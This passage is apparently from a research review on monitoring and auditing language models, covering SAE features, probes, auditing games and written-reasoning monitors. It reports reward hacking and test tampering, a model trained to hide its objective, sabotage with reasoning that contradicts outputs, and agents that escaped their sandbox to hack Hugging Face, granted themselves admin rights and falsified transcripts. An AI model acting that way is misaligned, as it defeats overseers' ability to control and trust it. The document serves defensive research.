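Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked how the monitor's probability changed over the written reasoning, in blocks of 64 tokens. In Llama it was high near the beginning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on its training data. The probability rose late in adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacks and was more even in those trained on a larger share. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens.

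An operator who wants to stop a response early would therefore need a different rule for each model. A monitor that classified a response after its first 64 tokens would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

Wilhelm and colleagues interpret the early signal as evidence that reward hacking is a broad change in how the model works, not a decision made at the last moment. I am less sure, because a detector of fine-tuned versions would also produce an early signal. A model has usually had little chance to cheat in its first few dozen tokens, but its adapter is already affecting every activation. The experiment did not separately record when each hack began.

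Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by one model, Qwen3-8B, at programming contest problems, with up to three turns per attempt. A second language model labelled an attempt as a shortcut if, for example, the code tampered with the tests or contained the expected outputs instead of computing them. The researchers then compared shortcuts with honest attempts by the same model at the same problem, so a classifier could not do well by recognising a particular fine-tuned model or by learning which problems were easy to cheat on.

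Jiang and colleagues' main activation monitor gives each token a linear score based on raw activations from two layers and averages the eight highest scores. Its AUROC was 0.987, and it had already reached 0.949 after 75% of the final turn. In the version of the task where the model could not edit the tests, the AUROC was only 0.716 after 25% of the turn. They caution that these percentages are relative to the end of the turn, so a high score at 75% may come after the shortcut is already in the code.

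Much of this evidence was in the text. A logistic regression on 22 simple properties of the finished files, with no access to activations, reached 0.985. The activation monitor had the advantage of working before the files were finished. It also proved harder to evade during training. When the researchers penalised the model for shortcuts detected by a classifier based on word frequencies, the model learned to write shortcuts that the classifier missed, and the classifier's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation monitor that was not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

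The study also shows that a monitor's performance depends heavily on which examples are labelled positive. For some monitors, the training data labelled shortcuts as positive only if they had fooled the visible tests, and labelled failed attempts as negative. When the model could edit the tests, these monitors' AUROCs for distinguishing attempted shortcuts from honest work ranged from 0.133 to 0.650, and most were worse than guessing. An agent that tries to cheat and fails is still a safety problem, but this labelling trained the monitors to classify such attempts as harmless.

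### A feature for a toxic persona

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, used an SAE to investigate what the fine-tuning had changed. It also produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

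The SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions likely to bring out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning, then artificially raised each of the top 1,000 in the original model to find out which made it misaligned. Lowering the ten features with the strongest effect reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

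The most effective feature was #10, called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without morals. Its highest activation on a prompt separated such jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

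This suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o had presumably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and a toxic character makes bad advice more likely. Raising feature #10 in the original model made it better at predicting every bad-advice dataset. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the loss by making the toxic character more active, which also led to other bad behavior.

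Among models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the rise in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so this was only partly a test on new cases. They had also started with questions already known to reveal the problem. To find out whether these questions were necessary, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data. Feature #10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A reader of the top 100 descriptions would have seen all four, but would not yet have known which features mattered.

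Most of the other descriptions may be irrelevant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most after similar fine-tuning of other models. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model, while those for refusal and empathetic language fell. The result from GPT-4o therefore seems to hold for other models, but an auditor would still have to sort through many features to find the relevant ones.

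Wang and colleagues say SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods. They also cite concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who found, without an SAE, a direction that controls misalignment. They did this by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. That method requires somebody to have already found misaligned answers, while ranking SAE features on the fine-tuning data does not.

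### Did the feature rise before the behavior changed?

Wang and colleagues present their method as a possible early warning system. Their main evidence comes from models fine-tuned on different mixtures of good and bad data. Feature #10 was substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at higher shares of bad data; 25% was enough for health advice and 75% for insecure code.

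But these were separate models, each trained on its own mixture. The experiment shows that the feature can respond to a smaller amount of bad data than the behavioral test can. It did not test whether the feature rises before the behavior changes as a single model trains. A developer who checked the feature after fine-tuning on the 5% mixture would learn that something was wrong with the data, which is useful, but the model might never have become misaligned.

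Whether a model scores 0% also depends on the number of questions in the test. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests each model on 72 questions, asked once each, and classifies it as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. A model that gave misaligned answers 1% of the time would have a 48% chance of giving none in 72 answers. A small test could therefore miss early misaligned behavior and make a feature seem to rise before the behavior began.

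Whether behavioral tests detect misalignment also depends on which questions they include. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. It too scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although feature #10 was more active than in a model trained without cheating. The model did worse on all three of the other behavioral tests they tried, so a broader set of questions also revealed the problem that the main test missed. It was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have, to remove safety checks, and to invent facts about events after its training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly finds that a low overall misalignment rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviors.

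Feature #10, the toxic persona feature, was also not very active in models that showed one kind of bad behavior. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on certain answers written by people, it began to give somewhat incoherent and sometimes harmful responses. One recommended urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbor. The researchers think the cause was different from that of emergent misalignment, which is plausible, but an alarm based on this feature would still have missed the behavior.

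Developers can also monitor fine-tuning without looking at activations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers saved a copy of each model every five training steps and tested each copy's behavior. On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill they were being taught before any misalignment appeared, so a developer could stop training there and lose little of the skill. An SAE would have to improve on this simpler procedure, and Wang's experiments did not compare the two.

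### Probes for strategic deception

The other common way to make a model misbehave is to put it in a situation that encourages deception. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used this approach with Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained linear probes on simple material, such as pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including a trading agent that conceals its use of inside information and a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge.

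The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged this insufficient for a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes responded to the topic of deception when the response was not deceptive. The 1% false alarm rate came from chat unrelated to deception, so the rate would probably be higher among users who discuss fraud, write crime fiction or ask about AI safety. Even at 1%, if one response in a thousand were deceptive, only about 9% of alarms would be correct.

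This is the Apollo Research study that DeepMind's team cited as an early case of linear probes beating SAE probes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a more recent comparison on Gemma-2-27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained the same kinds of probe on raw activations and on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer, using 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested the probes on four different kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression.

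| Test | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user that the model is something it isn't | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous subject | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Most of these scores are no better than guessing, so they are weak evidence about which input is better. In a second, more informative comparison, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, then used the model's activations at that point to train and test a new probe within each dataset. The AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 for both raw activations and SAE features. The SAE had preserved about as much of the relevant information as the raw activations contained, but it had not helped the probes recognise a new kind of lie.

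An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In Mistral Small, another open model, the AUROC fell to 0.13 when a probe trained on one kind of lie was tested on another, denials of dangerous knowledge.

Deception may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed the direction it had found, and trained another, repeating this until the probes stopped working. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Some of these directions may reflect differences in wording between the two sets of arguments. But if even a few represent separate aspects of deception, an alarm on one SAE feature would cover only a small part of deception.

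### Reward hacking without special training

Goodfire has also built monitors for reward hacking, and they don't rely on SAEs. For *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), its researchers wrote simple examples of code with and without cheating and subtracted the average activations on one group from those on the other. To interpret the resulting direction, they looked for internet text on which it was most active, just as researchers do with SAE features. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests. Goodfire then used activation probes to detect the signal.

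The models in these tests had received no special training to cheat. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents. It reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. That range depends on a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, as well as more blatant cheating. According to Goodfire, which sells monitoring tools, the probes caught hacks that a monitor that read the models' written reasoning missed, and they worked well on data they were not trained on.

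If that holds up, it is better evidence for monitoring activations than any of the experiments with adapters, because probes trained on artificial examples detected cheating that nobody had deliberately introduced. It also weakens the case for SAEs on this task, because Goodfire, which has more experience with SAEs than almost any other company, used probes to detect a fault it could name in advance.

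### From artificial faults to unprompted ones

A test with an artificial fault is most informative when the monitor fails to detect it. If a probe trained on fabrications cannot recognise a false denial in a test, there is little reason to expect it to recognise one in deployment. Success is harder to interpret because the artificial fault may be easier to detect than a natural one.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes detection easier. Minder and colleagues found that the broad training used to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace, unlike the narrow fine-tuning that researchers use to create faults. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. When they added an equal amount, a language model that had identified most of the hidden training subjects mostly failed to do so. Adding unrelated data makes the test more realistic but can weaken the fault.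 One small Llama model learned its false facts less well when unrelated data was present.

Experiments that prompt a model to deceive have a different problem, because the model may not be trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues raise this doubt about the insider-trading test, in which the model is told that it is a trading bot with an elaborate backstory and may regard the whole exchange as fiction. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be most likely to write prompts from a similar honesty test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another test, a user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then frequently explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive the user would not normally do.

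A model fine-tuned to lie in a certain situation may do so by reflex, and a monitor that detects such lies may miss planned ones. Researchers can investigate this by changing what the model is told about its audience and checking whether its answers change. Few of the studies above did this.

Natural examples would avoid these problems, but they can take a lot of work to collect. Jiang and colleagues used prompts that permitted shortcuts because Qwen3-8B rarely took them otherwise. Under a neutral prompt, they found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. At that rate, a test set with 500 natural shortcuts would require about 56,000 attempts, and someone would have to label them all. Their monitors still had an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00 on attempts made without permission to cheat. Reward hacking in code is a favorable case, however, because a judge can inspect the finished files. A lie about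 what a model believes or intends may leave nothing comparable to inspect.

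## Auditing exercises with a hidden flaw

In the experiments above, the people building the monitor knew which fault it had to detect. A developer checking a new model often doesn't, and SAEs ought to be most useful then. The main alternative is behavioral auditing, where the developer gives the model inputs and studies what it writes.

Researchers compare the two in blind exercises. A red team trains a fault into a model. Auditors who know nothing about that training then investigate the model and report what they think is wrong with it. The red team grades their reports.

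### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known exercise. It concerns reward models, which imitate human judgments to score a chatbot's answers during training. If a reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them and earn high scores for answers people don't want.

The red team invented 52 biases, or supposed mistakes in how reward models score answers. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented the biases as the findings of a fictional Oxford study. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them in its answers and held out the other five as a test. The model also exploited held-out biases. The only connection between the behaviors is the documents'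 claim that reward models give them high scores, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

By default the model readily admitted this, so the red team also trained it to hide its reasons. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it replied vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavor.

### Four teams, three correct answers

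Four teams audited the model, and all but one could examine a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked for its root cause and a list of anything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviors to errors in reward models and identify the biases.

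The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Every successful team made its breakthrough by finding the training documents that described the biases. In the fastest audit, one researcher found them in 90 minutes. The auditors could then copy the biases from the documents or ask the model what it knew about reward models. The model would discuss the biases as facts about the world but concealed that it acted on them.

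Four teams are too few to rank methods, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. The model's training data included a small set of documents that explained what was wrong with it, an advantage that auditors of a real model may not have.

### From a feature to the documents

The fastest team used an SAE. Its researcher gave the model short texts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and listed the features active on them. The training passages that most strongly activated one of these features described biases in reward models. These passages came from the synthetic documents, so the researcher found the answer without having to suspect reward models in advance.

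This astonished Anthropic at first, because the researcher seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But the feature might have been active on both the researcher's prompt and the synthetic documents just because both discuss unintended behavior in AI systems. Anthropic tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same sentence as the query, the search found the documents equally well. The fastest win is therefore poor evidence that the audit needed an SAE.

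Anthropic's better evidence starts from the model's behavior. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and wants to know why. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes. But while the model is writing the recipe, SAE features for reward-model biases are active alongside those for cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, Anthropic established that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The SAE features linked the behavior to a cause that appears nowhere in the recipe, although the researchers already knew the answer when they ran this test.

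### What the auditors learned from behavior

The auditors found many clues through conversation alone, including a long list of odd habits. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. When the prefilled text looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding mentioning reward models.

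Another attack had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The red team had trained the model to keep its secret when it answered as an assistant, but not when it wrote as a user. A related attack asked it to complete a third-person passage about an assistant. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the original success rates. Information about reward-model biases appeared in 1.2% of samples written as a user and 11.4% of those written in the third person.

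Leak rates this low are still useful to an auditor who can take many samples. At a rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would have a 70% chance of containing at least one leak, and at 11.4%, 20 samples would have a 91% chance. An auditor who noticed the words "reward model" in a leak and could search the training data would then be close to finding the hidden flaw without having used an SAE.

These attacks work only if the concealment training has gaps. Sheshadri and colleagues reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist a wider range of questioning. Both attacks then failed almost completely in 100 attempts each. The user-side result is weak evidence of a change, since a true rate of 1.2% would produce no leaks in 100 attempts about 30% of the time. The other attack's drop from 11.4% is much too large to be chance.

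### Does the SAE need the incriminating documents?

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies used AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the same hidden-objective model along with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the rates may somewhat overstate the agent's ability.

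The SAE's training data made a decisive difference. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recall that the earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model. They failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then reran the audit with a different agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE did not reliably help, whether or not the agent could also search the model's training data. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. (Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, could find the root cause even without the training data.)

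Search worked very well when the agents searched the right data. When they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the synthetic documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional Oxford study almost immediately. They did worse when they could also search data from the later stages, because they expected the flaw to come from those stages and spent most of their effort there.

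These results support the objection that the SAE led to the documents in the original exercise because its own training had included them, and that anyone who had the documents could have searched them directly. This correctly explains the 90-minute win, but it is less convincing for the omelette, where a search engine had nothing to match. The conditions under which SAEs worked are realistic for a model's developer, which can train an SAE on its own training data, but most outside auditors couldn't reproduce them.

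Faults that no document describes are a bigger problem. If a model learns to cheat because cheating earns a high score, its training data may contain nothing that explains the habit. An SAE could still help if the fault involves a concept common enough to have a feature, as when OpenAI linked emergent misalignment to a toxic persona feature. The reward-model biases were a hard case for a generic SAE because the red team had made them up, so ordinary text would not mention them.

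One result from Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that a generic SAE may be enough. They took a public SAE from Goodfire, trained on ordinary conversations with the original Llama, and applied it to their replica. They added up each feature's activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active when the model exploited quite different biases, such as quoting a country's population in brackets or encouraging people to vote, and also on the synthetic documents.

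But an auditor could easily have passed over it. In the original Llama, the feature activated mainly on chemistry terms and other technical text, and only partly on text about machine learning, so its usual label would not have helped. The researchers knew what they were looking for and didn't run a blind audit. They are unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

### Concealing and confessing responses

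An independent researcher used the replica to look for features of concealment. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one response that hides the objective and one that admits it. For each response, the researcher averaged the activations over all tokens, passed the average through the Goodfire SAE, and compared the two groups on each of 65,536 features. The researcher's follow-up paper, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, reports that 43 features were consistently more active in the concealing responses. To account for the number of features tested, the comparison required a p-value below about 0.0000008.

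A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but the difference can be too small for a monitor to use. The most significant of the example features had a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. With 3,573 responses in each group, the test in the researcher's code would give that p-value for a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. If the values were normally distributed, the feature would have an AUROC of only about 0.58. A classifier that combined all 43 features might do better, but the researcher did not train one.

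Some of the features also reflect wording that anyone can see in the responses. One was often active on stock phrases where the model calls itself an AI language model, and another on replies that begin by praising the question. When the researcher ran the original Llama, which had no hidden objective, on the same responses, the praise feature still showed half the difference.

Feature 33404 showed almost no difference in the original model, so the wording alone does not explain the difference in the replica. But the pairs came from the data used to train the replica to conceal its objective, so the feature may reflect familiarity with those responses. Testing the feature on new conversations would help settle this, as would switching it off to see whether the replica then confesses.

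The differences disappeared when the researcher included the whole conversation instead of only the response. The researcher takes this to mean that the signal is confined to the response, but truncation may be a simpler explanation. The published code cuts off each text after 512 tokens. If the same limit applied to the test on whole conversations, it would have removed the response from many of them and left two identical texts to compare.

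### Automated audits of 56 models

A single hidden objective is a narrow test of auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. For each behavior, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Both models in each pair were trained to resist questioning by imitating replies that gave nothing away, and one was also penalized for confessing, which made it harder to audit.

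The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
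|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioral auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| SAE features | Little benefit |

The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the replies. Without it, the agent made poor use of the same tools. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying more prompts, which requires no access to activations.

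The SAE did help in one case. Some of the models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of them, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, on the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling, 15 with text completion with a helper, and 14 with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

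In another case, the agent failed to use the right clue. One model wrote code that contained the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The SAE returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for that cheat. A better auditor might have made the connection, and since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest current model, the benchmark may underestimate what an SAE can contribute.

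### How fair was the comparison?

AuditBench restricted its SAE tool more than an auditor at a developer would need to. The tool ran each model on 50 fixed prompts that the agent could not choose, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and filtered out features related to grammar and groups of features without a coherent theme. If the agent noticed something odd in a conversation, it could not list the features active at that moment. Anthropic used such a list to connect the omelette to reward-model biases. The tool also didn't compare features before and after fine-tuning, the method OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature.

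Fixed prompts work poorly when a behavior has a narrow trigger. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation tools helped to find this. An SAE can only show which features are active on the text an auditor supplies, and that text included no messages from anyone at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training.

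The prompting tools also had an advantage, however. Text completion has a model continue raw text, and half of the models had learned their behavior from raw documents. On those models, text completion succeeded in 82.6–86.6% of runs, depending on the concealment training. It helped much less on the models that had learned from conversations. Among those with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the models. But narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually clear traces in activations, which should have helped the SAE, and the SAE still helped little.

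AuditBench also doesn't test whether an auditor can recognize a healthy model. All 56 of its models have a fault, and wrong guesses are not penalized as long as one of the auditor's ten guesses is right. An auditor who reported ten faults in every healthy model would be of little use to a developer. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included healthy models in a much smaller test. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so this task was easier than finding the behaviors in AuditBench.

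### Asking the model with extra training

Some newer auditing methods change the model's weights instead of reading its activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of one model to have known behaviors, then trained one set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behavior. An auditor can add these weights to a new copy and ask what it has learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses activations. After correcting a fault in some of the models' training data, Sheshadri and colleagues measured a 58.0% success rate for the best prompting tool, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it first seemed.

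On the replica of the hidden-objective model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, while two were revealed without it. The adapter never revealed that the model was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work out what the behaviors had in common. Anthropic's document-trained SAE had helped most with that step.

The adapter also gave a weak signal in a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which models deliberately hid their abilities. Ten detection methods, including prompting and probes, had failed to identify those models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses reported some such behavior, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that hid no abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a simpler procedure: fine-tuning the suspect model on a small, fixed set of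 examples. This can bring out a hidden behavior even when the auditor doesn't know its trigger. Nobody has yet compared this procedure with the other methods.

### Explaining behavior that nobody implanted

In all these exercises, researchers planted the flaw. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead studied models with no planted flaw. They collected unexpected behavior, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, then edited the prompts and sampled new responses to measure whether each edit changed the behavior. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to predict the results. It did no better with an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone.

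The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the agent could usually see both in the transcript already. The tools almost never provided the causal connection between the two. Most of the behaviors were also simple, so the result may not apply to a model that is hiding an elaborate plan.

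## What written reasoning reveals and what it omits

Karvonen and colleagues' agent predicted a model's behavior as well from the transcript alone as with an SAE. Transcripts of current models often include long written reasoning, which an operator with access can read to monitor the model. The value an activation monitor can add depends on how often this reasoning omits important information.

### What text monitors catch

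Developers mostly grade a model's final answer or the result of its work, so training shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through the reasoning's effect on the grade. A model might be penalized for admitting in its answer that it cheated, but not for planning the cheat in its reasoning. Activations aren't graded directly either, but people can't read them without special tools.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests why reading the reasoning helps. OpenAI describes the test in the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The institute gave Astra hard, simulated hacking challenges. In the runs most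 likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets were in scope, but still often attacked targets that were not. Someone who saw only the attacks might have thought Astra had misunderstood the rules.

The reasoning can also contradict what a model tells its user. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. According to the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to give outputs that did not match its reasoning.

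Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of a key component of the company's training-time monitoring, using realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to count as a severe issue. In one miss, the model had stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In another, the monitor misclassified an attempted hack as inefficient tool use. Both transcripts contained the evidence, but the monitor misinterpreted it.

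A text monitor needs no access to activations, so an operator can use the same one on models from several companies. It can also explain an alarm in a sentence, while a probe gives only a score. But outsiders can't always see a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It couldn't see the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to use the older GPT-5.5 for one of its comparisons.

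### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on July 8 and that the attack peaked from July 11 to 13.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, without direct internet access. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the hard tasks were a significant reason agents began probing the systems around them. They found a way out through Artifactory, a software service on OpenAI's network, and used it as a message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

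OpenAI writes that its current monitor of written reasoning would have detected the agents' early activity and alerted security staff over a day before the break-in, had it been running. OpenAI had concentrated its earlier monitoring on internal coding, so research evaluations like this one did not have the same protection.

This is good evidence that OpenAI should have had a monitor running. It is weaker evidence about written reasoning, because the current monitor also examines the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments, another OpenAI system, which reviews risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the incident is not a blind test of the monitor. We also can't tell from one detected attack how often the monitor would page the security team unnecessarily.

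The reasoning was more clearly useful afterwards. OpenAI searched the reasoning saved from one of the training runs behind the model and found that agents had probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more often as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the timestamp. Training rewarded behavior like this. OpenAI also found agents passing each other data through improvised channels, which became sharply more common during training. Because the reasoning was saved as text, OpenAI could search it for these behaviors without having decided in advance what to look for.

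Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the published investigations do not mention activations. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. With a working copy, they could have recomputed the activations by running the transcripts through it. Instead, they had only the text, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

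### Influences the model leaves out

Anthropic writes that it has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. One basis for this is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the open model DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

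Newer models still leave things out of their written reasoning. In OpenAI's "Health Queries: Patient Opinion" test, a controlled addition to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Writing at greater length did not fix this. Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning was less candid than Sol's.

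An activation monitor would not necessarily show whether a hint affected the model's answer. A model that reads a hint presumably represents it in its activations whether or not it uses it, so a feature for "the user's opinion" could be active in both cases. Testing the hint's effect would require removing it, or switching the feature off, and seeing whether the answer changes.

Activations can be more informative when the model adds something that was not in the prompt. In *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, the commentator akulakov describes a transcript in which a tool that translates activations into text detected an intention to fool an automated check. This intention did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

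### Reasoning without writing

A model may also do a task without writing any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this ability in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They had models answer questions with no written reasoning and recorded how long people needed for the same questions. GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models can answer this reliably, measured by the time people need, has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

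Astra seems to be well above that trend. OpenAI found that it could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task models can do this way may have increased about tenfold, which would take a little over three years at one doubling a year. If the starting point was close to GPT-5.5's three minutes, Astra can do about half an hour of human work without written reasoning.

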